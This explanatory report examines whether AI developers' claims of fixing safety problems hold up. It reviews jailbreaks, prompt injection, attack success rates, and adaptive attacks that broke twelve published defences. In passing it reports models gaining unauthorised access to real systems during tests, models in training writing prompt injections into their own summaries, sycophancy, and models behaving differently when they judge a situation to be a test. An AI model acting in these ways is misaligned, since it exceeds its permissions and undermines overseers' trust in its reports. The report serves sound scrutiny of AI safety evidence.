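# The credibility of developer claims that an AI safety problem has been fixed

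## What does it mean to say that an AI safety problem has been fixed?

AI developers regularly find, or hear from outsiders, that one of their models does something dangerous. For example, a chatbot might explain how to make a weapon, or an email assistant might obey a command that a stranger hid in a message. Often the developer soon makes a fix claim, which is a public statement that it has removed or reduced a known safety problem. The change it made is called a mitigation, a term that covers anything meant to make the harmful behaviour rarer or less harmful, whether or not it removes the cause.

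In a hypothetical case, a user tells a chatbot that he is writing a thriller and asks which cleaning products his villain should mix to gas a room. The chatbot names them, with quantities. The exchange spreads online, and the next day the company posts, "We have fixed this." The company may mean that it has fixed the instance, so that the chatbot now refuses the exact thriller prompt. It may mean that it has fixed the class, so that the chatbot refuses requests of this kind whether the user mentions a thriller, a chemistry class or no reason at all, and whether he writes in English or Polish. Or it may mean that it has fixed the harm, so that nobody gets gassing instructions from the chatbot any more, by any route.

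An employee can check the instance in a few minutes. To check the class, the company has to collect rewordings and decide where the class ends. To check the harm, it needs people who try hard to get the recipe by methods the company did not think of, and some monitoring of real users' behavior.

The gap between fixing one instance of a problem and fixing the whole class can be measured. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected prompts that had drawn usable harmful answers from freely downloadable language models, 50 for each model. It then tested four experimental patches on four small models. All the patches used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal signals towards refusal while it runs, without changing the trained model. The tests included 19 harmful variants of each original prompt (paraphrases, French and Spanish translations, and changes of spelling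 and punctuation) and 10 harmless prompts that shared its structure or its alarming words. Before any patch, the models already refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful prompts, although they had answered the originals. A model's refusal of one wording is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse another. With the patches on, refusals rose to between 58.5% and 95.6%, depending on the model and the method.

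The harmless prompts tested for false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. A developer can stop almost any class of dangerous answer if it accepts enough false positives. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, one patch raised refusals of harmful prompts from 18% to 87%, but the share of harmless look-alikes that the model did not refuse fell from 99% to 28%. Another patch, on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, lowered the model's score by 0.07 points on a standard knowledge exam and by 26 points on the harmless look-alikes, so a developer who looked only at the exam would have missed the damage. Some patches had a better trade-off. With the best-balanced one, a small Qwen model refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and did not refuse 94% of the harmless ones. These are laboratory patches on small models, so the figures are weak evidence about a commercial chatbot, though the same testing method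 would work just as well on one.

### Attacks, misbehaviour and tests

A safeguard is a protection in or around a model, such as training to refuse, a filter or account monitoring. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, describes jailbreaks that put a request into Morse code, translate it into Swahili, or break it into innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but people keep finding new ones. When a request is broken up, none of the separate questions belongs to the class of dangerous requests, so a developer could block every request in that class and still leave the harm possible.

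In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model approves it.

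Misalignment covers cases where a model acts against what its developer or user intends without anyone having tricked it. Because there is no attacker's prompt to block, the developer first has to find out which situations trigger the behaviour.

Developers look for all these faults by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They often report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour a safeguard should stop. The number depends on how the testers count. One set of developers' figures in Bengio and colleagues' review gives the share of prompt injections that succeeded within ten attempts, which will normally be higher than the share that succeed at the first. (Those rates fell for models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but remained fairly high.)

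Much of this evidence reaches the public in a system card, a report published with a model that describes the developer's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.5* (2026) states that, unless otherwise noted, its results come from offline evaluations, which are tests run outside the live product. Such tests can support a claim about a class of prompts, but they are weaker support for a claim about what happens to the public.

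Outsiders also tend to test at the scope of harm. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes an investigation by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its investigators got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. A full test of the harm would also have to establish whether the plans would work.

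### Why repairing a model differs from patching code

An ordinary program follows its lines of code, so when someone finds a flaw, a programmer can usually locate the lines responsible and rewrite them. The industry keeps a public catalogue, CVE, in which each known flaw has its own number. Software patches also fail, often enough that researchers have counted the failures. A language model has no line of code that makes it answer the thriller writer. As Bengio and colleagues explain, it learns from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Training adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, known as weights, until the outputs improve. Developers generally cannot identify the weights behind one bad answer and correct them without affecting anything else.

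SQL injection is a security problem that programmers can fix at its root. The attacker types a command in SQL, a language for querying databases, into a web form that expects something else, such as a name. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping commands and data apart, so that the database can never treat the input as a command. David C argues that language models offer no way to enforce such a separation. A model receives a recruiter's instructions and a candidate's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training or labels can make it favour the recruiter's part, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" it.

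A chatbot usually picks each next piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Canesse and colleagues turned this randomness off when they collected their failures, so that they could attribute each one to the model and the prompt. Users of a commercial chatbot seldom have that option, and a single refusal when they retype a prompt is not enough to show that the developer has fixed even that one failure.

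Vendors have been slow to update their procedures to reflect any of this. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports of security flaws, found that 82% had no disclosure policy specific to AI. It also raises the question of how a data scientist could "patch" a reported flaw at all, and mentions retraining as one possibility.

### What developers can change

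Retraining changes the model's weights. In the usual procedure, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the developer first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes its own responses, and the developer scores them and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because this changes only how likely responses are, retraining can make the gas recipe rare across many wordings, including some absent from the training examples, but it cannot guarantee that the recipe never appears. Adversarial training adds known attacks to the same process. It needs examples of the failure, and Bengio and colleagues describe the outcome as a "cat and mouse" game in which developers train against the latest attacks while attackers look for the next ones.

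Researchers disagree about how deeply safety training changes a model. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that the change is shallow: the training acts mainly on the first few words or word-pieces of a response, and in some experiments further training on as few as 10 hostile examples was enough to undo it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) interprets similar evidence more cautiously. In the models that researchers have examined, some safety training seems to change refusals more readily than the underlying knowledge, but this does not establish that safety training only ever changes how a model responds. Even on this cautious reading, a developer cannot show that a model has lost the underlying knowledge just by showing that it refuses a request.

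A developer can keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Because the first stage of training takes weeks or months, this is mostly a way to fix newly found faults in the next model. "Unlearning" methods are meant to suppress knowledge after training, but current ones can fail under attack and can damage other abilities.

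A quicker approach is to add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The main model can still write the recipe, and the user will get it if the classifier misses it. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. A filter that only looks for known bad phrases is much weaker because, as David C points out, an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

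The quickest kind of fix is to change the system prompt, the instructions that the developer places ahead of each conversation. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who announced the new system prompt as a "first fix" and an "antidote". OpenAI later wrote that the new prompt had mitigated much of the harm, and that it had then withdrawn the whole update, which took about 24 hours. Returning to the earlier model removed everything the update had added, including its improvements.

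Developers can sometimes prevent the harm without fixing the whole class of problems, by removing a feature or restricting what a model has permission to do. If an assistant that reads strangers' emails can't send money or open private files, a hidden instruction may still fool it, but the attacker won't get any money or files. David C favours such limits, enforced by ordinary software outside the model. They also make the assistant less useful.

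OpenAI tried several of these repairs on one harmless fault, its models' habit of mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired a "Nerdy" personality setting in March 2026, removed the training reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of training data. Mentions dropped in GPT-5.4. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy setting, because its training had begun before the company found the cause. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for relevant cases. The instruction suppressed the habit but left it in the model's weights, and OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted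 the creatures back.

All these repairs depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. If it has released the weights for download, anyone can keep an old copy or remove the protections, and the developer cannot force them to update.

### Three ways a claim can be wrong

Suppose the company in the invented case wrote "We have fixed this" after one employee retyped the thriller prompt once and saw a refusal. If the chatbot still answers that prompt one time in five, the claim was false when the company made it, even if nobody lied. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, its offline evaluations generally looked good and the users in a small trial liked the new model, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch specifically tracked sycophancy. A company that checks a repair with the wrong test can similarly believe that a problem is fixed when it isn't.

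Suppose instead that the thriller prompt and its close rewordings now fail every time, but the same request in Morse code succeeds. The company's claim is true of the instance and a small class around it, but most readers will have taken it to be about the harm. In this report, a claim is overstated if it was false when made or if it covers less than its wording suggests.

A claim can also be true, as readers understand it, when the developer makes it, and fail later because of a new attack, a new model or a new use. The developer has not overstated the fix in that case, but if it knows the claim no longer holds and leaves it standing, it is at fault for not correcting it.

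Whether a new jailbreak disproves a claimed fix depends on what the developer claimed. A jailbreak invented in June would often have worked in May too, had anyone thought of it. If so, it disproves a May announcement that nobody could get the recipe, but not a May announcement that the chatbot resisted a list of jailbreaks known at the time. The minimal standard in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, is closer to the second announcement. It requires reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Several leading models did not meet it.

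An old fault can return in a new model, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5. It can also return when someone trains a repaired model further for a new use, even without any ill intent. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers an explanation for the finding that further training on a set of maths problems can break a model's safety behaviour. According to the paper, that behaviour depends on a small number of directions in which the weights could move. Training on maths at first pushes the weights in other directions, so it looks safe, but as training continues the changes can drift into the directions that matter. If a customer trained the repaired chatbot to tutor algebra, their copy could start answering the thriller writer again, while the company's own copy still refused.

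## How do developers word their claims?

In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "that we've made safe for general use". Three weeks later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that a new safety classifier blocked one jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". The first claim covers anything the public might do with the model, and it is hard to say what result would disprove it. The second is only about one technique, so an outsider who knew that technique could run it a few hundred times and count how often the classifier failed to block it.

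Six details determine how much a developer commits to when it claims a fix: the verb (fixed, mitigated, reduced, blocked), the scope, the baseline, any figures, who ran the test, and the date, including any date after which the developer no longer stands behind the claim. Prompt injection is a good example of how these details change over time, because Anthropic has published attack rates for its browser agent since August 2025.

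### Prompt injection

That month Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its Claude models read web pages and click on things for a user. When the extension acted without asking permission, 23.6% of Anthropic's test attacks succeeded without mitigations and 11.2% succeeded with them. For attacks specific to browsers, such as malicious code hidden in form fields, eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported that the success rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic wrote that "some vulnerabilities remain to be fixed" before it could release the extension generally. Simon Willison, a programmer who has long blogged about prompt injection, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate".

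By the launch of Opus 4.5 in late 2025, Anthropic was testing with an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 tries in each test environment. Its attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model without safeguards, 7.6% with the pilot's original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones, so the original safeguards did very little for Opus 4.5 on this test. Anthropic began its announcement by claiming "a new standard in robustness", but it also wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune. In August it had written about vulnerabilities as things to fix before a general release, but it now opened the extension to everyone on its Max subscription plan while telling them that the problem was far from solved.

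An attacker who can keep trying succeeds much more often than 1.4% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a separate benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The attacker's success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The rate also depends on the kind of task. VentureBeat found in the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 that all 200 attempts failed in a coding environment. On a graphical interface, an attacker had a 57.1% chance of getting through by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. Anthropic published both figures, but quoting only the coding result would have been true and badly misleading.

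In the system card for Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic reported on 129 browser scenarios with ten attack attempts in each. Against the bare model, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and none succeeded with "auto mode" on. Auto mode combines detectors that look for planted instructions in what the model reads with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder reported in its headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection.

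Anthropic itself made a much narrower claim, that no attack succeeded in those 129 scenarios with that set of safeguards. In the card's coding tests with the detectors on, only 0.18% of attempts succeeded, but each scenario faced 200 attempts, and at least one succeeded in 4 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, but did not test the configuration that some Cowork users have, with the detectors but without auto mode. It has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, whose attack success rates may differ.

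Anthropic's figures appear to fall to zero when placed side by side. The row for Opus 4.8 combines figures from the May 2026 system card, as VentureBeat reported them, with a later result from the Opus 5 card.

| Model or product | Test | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome pilot, August 2025 | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
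| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 129 browser environments | 31.5% | 0.5%; later 0.08% with auto mode |
| Opus 5, 2026 | 129 browser environments, ten attempts each | 3.70% | 0% with auto mode |

The bare Opus 4.8 did far worse than the bare Opus 4.5, most likely because the test had become harder. Anthropic now selects environments where the model is certain to see the attack, and professional red-teamers supply the attacks. The comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 is fair because the Opus 5 card gives results for both on the same scenarios. The drop from 11.2% to 0% reflects both better defences and changes in the test.

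Anthropic gives a rate of "less than 0.08%" for Opus 4.8 on its help page for the extension, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. This figure probably comes from the same browser test, where one of 1,290 attempts succeeded (0.078%). Counted by scenario, that success is one in 129, or about 0.8%. Anthropic also warns users on the page that "the risk is not zero" and strongly advises them not to use the extension to manage financial accounts or process medical information. This advice is more useful than the percentage to someone deciding whether to give the agent access to a bank account.

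OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent mode that does similar work. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), posted on 22 December, describes how OpenAI trained an AI attacker to find injections by trial and error, using a simulator that showed how the agent would respond to each draft. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the new version to all Atlas users. It then wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

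OpenAI was extremely cautious about the problem as a whole, but it did not report how often attacks on the agent succeeded before or after the update. Readers can tell that the update will not stop every attack, but not whether it stops 10% or 90% of them. Anthropic's 1.4% figure is a bolder and more useful claim.

OpenAI published a measurement in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, but according to VentureBeat it covered only one point of entry, the connectors that link the model to other services, and used attacks that OpenAI already knew. Anthropic warns in its Opus 5 system card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", since a model may resist all of them and still fall to a new one. The warning is sound, though Anthropic has an interest in giving it, because its own tests use adaptive attacks (attacks that adjust to the defence) and look better as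 a result.

### One problem, several channels

A developer may describe the same fix more confidently in one place than in another. An OpenAI employee's post about an "antidote" to GPT-4o's flattery, read alone, could reasonably have suggested that the problem was nearly solved, but the company's later account was more modest.

The launch of Fable 5 has a similar gap. "Made safe for general use" also appears in the short description that the launch page supplies to search engines, which leaves out the page's explanation of the safeguards. Yet according to *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic had said at launch that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks. Both statements can be true if "safe" means "safe enough to release", but Anthropic did not say this in the opening of the post.

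In the system card for the same launch, Anthropic was more exact about some smaller faults, including some in child safety. It wrote that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat site, had "largely dealt with" them, and that it was working to address them in the training of future models. A technical reader can infer that the fix is in claude.ai's system prompt, and that a business using the model another way may not have it.

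System card summaries can also be selective. In that card's summary, Anthropic highlighted that Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. In the browser test in the Opus 5 card, 29.7% of attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 alone. Auto mode stopped every attack, so customers who use it may be well protected, but little of that protection would come from the model's own resistance.

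Anthropic hedges more in its risk reports, where it makes a case for how dangerous its models are. The August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026) makes the headline claim that catastrophic harm from known misalignment "is likely to be mitigated". For severe misalignment that pervades a model without the company's knowledge, the claim weakens to "somewhat likely". The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. This hedging is more honest than a flat "mitigated", but without a probability it is hard to say what would show that "somewhat likely" was wrong.

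At the end of that month Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic listed the changes it had made and conceded that "our process isn't perfect". OpenAI has started to publish reports of misbehaviour it notices in its own models. Willison highlighted one of the first six, in which OpenAI found that models in training had written prompt injections into the summaries they make for themselves when they run short of working space.

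### Fourteen statements compared

The next table lists fourteen statements, dated August 2025 to November 2026, about what a safeguard or repair does or has achieved. They were hand-picked to show different kinds of wording in different kinds of publication, with no more than two from any one document. Twelve are Anthropic's and two are OpenAI's. None are from Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, which may word their claims differently, so the counts apply only to these fourteen statements. Two of the statements come from documents not discussed above: OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

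| Statement | Verb | Scope | Comparison | Number | Who tested | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on the Chrome pilot, quoted by Willison | "reduced" | Extension acting without permission | No mitigations | 23.6% to 11.2% | Anthropic | August 2025 |
| Anthropic on Opus 4.5 in the browser | "substantially improve" | All Claude models in the extension | Original safeguards | 7.6% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Undated |
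| OpenAI on Atlas | "strengthened" | Safeguards against a new class of injections | None | None | No test of the update reported | 22 December 2025 |
| OpenAI on ChatGPT and distress | "continuing to advance" | Detecting and responding to distress | None | None | No result reported | 27 February 2026 |
| Anthropic launching Fable 5 | "made safe" | General use | None | None | Nobody named | 9 June 2026 |
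| Anthropic in the Fable 5 card | "largely dealt with" | Some faults on claude.ai | None | None | Nobody named | June 2026 |
| Anthropic redeploying Fable 5 | "blocked" | One reported technique | None | Over 99% | Nobody named for the figure; a US government centre tested the safeguards | 30 June 2026 |
| Anthropic on Opus 5 in the browser | "no attack succeeded" | 129 scenarios, auto mode on | Earlier models; no safeguards | 0 of 129 | Anthropic | 2026 |
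| Anthropic on Opus 5 in coding | "further reduced" | 40 scenarios | Without detectors | 0.56% to 0.18% | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attack tool | 2026 |
| Anthropic in its risk report | "likely to be mitigated" | Catastrophic harm from known and some unknown misalignment | None | None | Anthropic's own judgement | August 2026 |
| Anthropic on training tasks | "fixed" | Faulty training environments | None | Over 10% flagged | Anthropic | 31 August 2026 |
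| Anthropic on escapes from test environments | "blocks" | Attempts that a classifier flags | None | None | Nobody named | 31 August 2026 |
| Anthropic on its help page | "reduces" | Attacks combining known techniques | None for the figure | Under 0.08% | Anthropic | Undated |
| Anthropic launching Fable 5.2 | "guard against" | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology | None | None | Nobody named | 9 November 2026 |

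The only statement with the word "fixed" is about training environments, the practice tasks on which Anthropic trains its models. An engineer can correct a broken task much as a programmer corrects code, so the word fits a task better than a model. Six statements give a rate at which a safeguard holds or fails, and five of them concern prompt injection. The broadest claims, such as "made safe" for general use, include neither a number nor a named tester.

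None of the fourteen claims has an expiry date, and two have no publication date. This matters most for the help page, because its figure is for "our current configuration" and a reader cannot tell how long that has been current.

### Do the published tests support the conclusions?

A claim can be precise and still not follow from the tests behind it. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models lacked dangerous abilities. The companies weren't claiming to have fixed a problem, but as with a fix claim, they ran tests and told the public what the results meant for safety.

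His main complaint was that the companies seldom explained how they got from the results to the conclusion. OpenAI reported four tests of its o3 model's knowledge of biology. The model did so well on one that the test was nearly too easy to be useful, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help to novices making biological threats, without explaining what score would have led it to a different conclusion. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what they meant.

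Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies made their models look weaker than they were by withholding useful tools or allowing only one attempt. When other researchers reran some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with a better set-up, the score on one group of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. DeepMind recalculated one result to allow several attempts, and it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic ran the test and 0.51 when METR, an independent evaluator, ran it. Anthropic had noted that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's, but did not explain why.

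Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, so they cannot show how common the fault is. A conclusion can also be true even if the reasoning for it is bad. He accepted that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, and that DeepMind's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest the same of its models. The criticism that developers' explanations are incomplete is stronger, because anyone can check a report for the missing step.

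Broader surveys have found gaps in what developers disclose. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards (also called system cards). More than 90% included technical categories of information, but categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. It also found that leading developers differed widely in emphasis. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, Meta's for Llama 4 covered environmental footprint as well as safeguards, and OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety testing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with the STREAM standard for reporting such evaluations and urged developers to disclose more in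 the areas where they still disclose little.

Two papers from 2026 make similar criticisms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that model cards for downloadable models often rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the model was tested or which attacks succeeded. How much a card covered safety depended more on which company wrote it than on how many people used the model. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* proposes that a leading AI conference set such standards, including for claims that a mitigation is adequate. It argues that an outsider checking a claim of low risk to critical infrastructure would need to know the evaluation's scope, method and scoring criteria, and the raters' qualifications. Developers typically describe the method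 vaguely and use only internal testers.

Reviewers of the Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 system card raised Stein-Perlman's objection again in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's next threshold for biological danger, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. In 43% of the alignment test transcripts, Anthropic's tools found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers could not tell how far to discount the good results.

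Before publishing the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic gave another of its models, Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked whether the draft section on misalignment summarized them fairly. Mythos 5 found no misrepresentation in the findings it checked, but reported that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the section and published the review. An outside auditor with the same access would be more convincing than one of the company's own models, but the review compared the section's claims with internal evidence, which readers cannot do.

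## How often do safeguards hold when outsiders attack them?

Anthropic and OpenAI ran most of the tests behind the claims above and decided which results to publish. Outsiders have less reason to go easy on a safeguard. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks got past all 12 and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

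Most of the 14 authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and Nasr and colleagues published the paper at USENIX Security 2026, an academic conference on computer security. They picked defences that cover four approaches:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds a passage that a computer has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
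- **Training.** The designers of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained models on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that flag suspicious text.
- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspect text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction probably came from the material it was reading.

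Each attack was a loop in which the attacker proposed a text, scored how close it came to working, kept the best attempts and revised them. Nasr and colleagues automated this in three ways. One method used the model's internal calculations to choose changes of wording, another trained an attacking model by rewarding it for progress, and a third had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence they used the attacks they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacker had not just fooled the scoring.

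The researchers tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark in which an agent does chores such as managing a calendar. The table shows the results of the rewriting attack on 80 scenarios. The "fixed attack" is a standard template that comes with the benchmark. Every row uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro except the last, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries to first success |
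|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MetaSecAlign | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Spotlighting made almost no difference to the adaptive attacker, who needed a median of 14 queries with it and 13 without. PIGuard did best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks when it was on. Nasr and colleagues think it unclear whether the detectors would keep their modest resistance if someone tuned them to an acceptable rate of false positives.

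The other four defences did no better. The attacks succeeded up to 98% of the time against RPO, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, including some they had adapted to it, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it every time.

Human attackers did even better. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated rewriting attack attempted, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the automated attack had one run. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

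The 12 defeats out of 12 are much better evidence about the designers' tests, which had missed weaknesses that a determined attacker could find, than about how often safeguards fail in general. Nasr and colleagues did not choose their targets at random, and most were research methods or freely available detectors, generally tested one at a time. A commercial chatbot may have several layers of protection, plus staff who can suspend an account. The program attacking the detectors could also see how confident each detector was that it had found an attack, which a real attacker often could not. Nasr and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the defences.

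### Why a list of old attacks is a poor test

Anthropic's warning about fixed sets of known attacks applies to many of these designers' tests. Designers often consult published attacks while building a defence and then test it on similar ones, so a good score may show only that the defence can block attacks of that kind. An adaptive attack tests whether someone who can observe the defence in operation can get past it.

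With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the AgentDojo attack template every time, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer could have added a useless filter to this model, tested it with only the template and truthfully reported that no attack succeeded.

Knowing the defence also helps the attacker. The rewriting attack succeeded against MELON on a Llama model 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when it knew MELON's full design. Anthropic's 99% figure for the Fable 5 jailbreak does not measure how well the classifier would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

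Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern earlier that year in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on 100 cases, using agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. They tried two of the defences only on Vicuna because those did not suit the Llama agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. Ordinary attacks had succeeded against the Llama agent only 9% of the time, even when it had no defence. One detector caught 61 of the 100 original attacks, but after Zhan and colleagues adapted the attacks to it, it caught only 1 on Vicuna and 10 on Llama.

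These attackers had full access to the workings of the models and the defences. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually has no such access, so the study is better evidence of whether the defences can be beaten than of how often criminals would beat them.

More recent work has tested larger commercial models against attackers that see only the models' answers. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attack itself and the other two in 21 scenarios, such as trying to extract a password or get a bad paper accepted. Each pairing played every scenario five times, for 945 battles in all. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and retained information from earlier ones, while the defender started each round without it.

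| Defending model | Attacker succeeded in round 1 | Attacker succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% (25 of 315) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% (30 of 315) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% (53 of 315) |

Jain and colleagues' abstract for the machine learning conference ICML gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, for what appear to be the same battles. On either set of figures, a test that stopped after one round would have missed nearly all the failures.

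Some of that increase comes from having more attempts, but Jain and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from the effect of learning in three scenarios. With 15 attempts per battle, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles. An attacker with the same number of attempts but no memory of them won none of 36. The experiment was small and used selected scenarios, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

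They also saved the attacks from 62 successful battles and replayed them unchanged. The saved attacks worked in 125 of 186 trials (67%) against the model they had originally beaten, and in 44 of 372 (12%) against the other two models. A developer who tests a new model on attacks that beat a different one may therefore see a reassuring score that has little to do with the new model's defences. A single failed rerun is also weak evidence of a fix, because a third of the replays against the original model failed although nobody had repaired anything.

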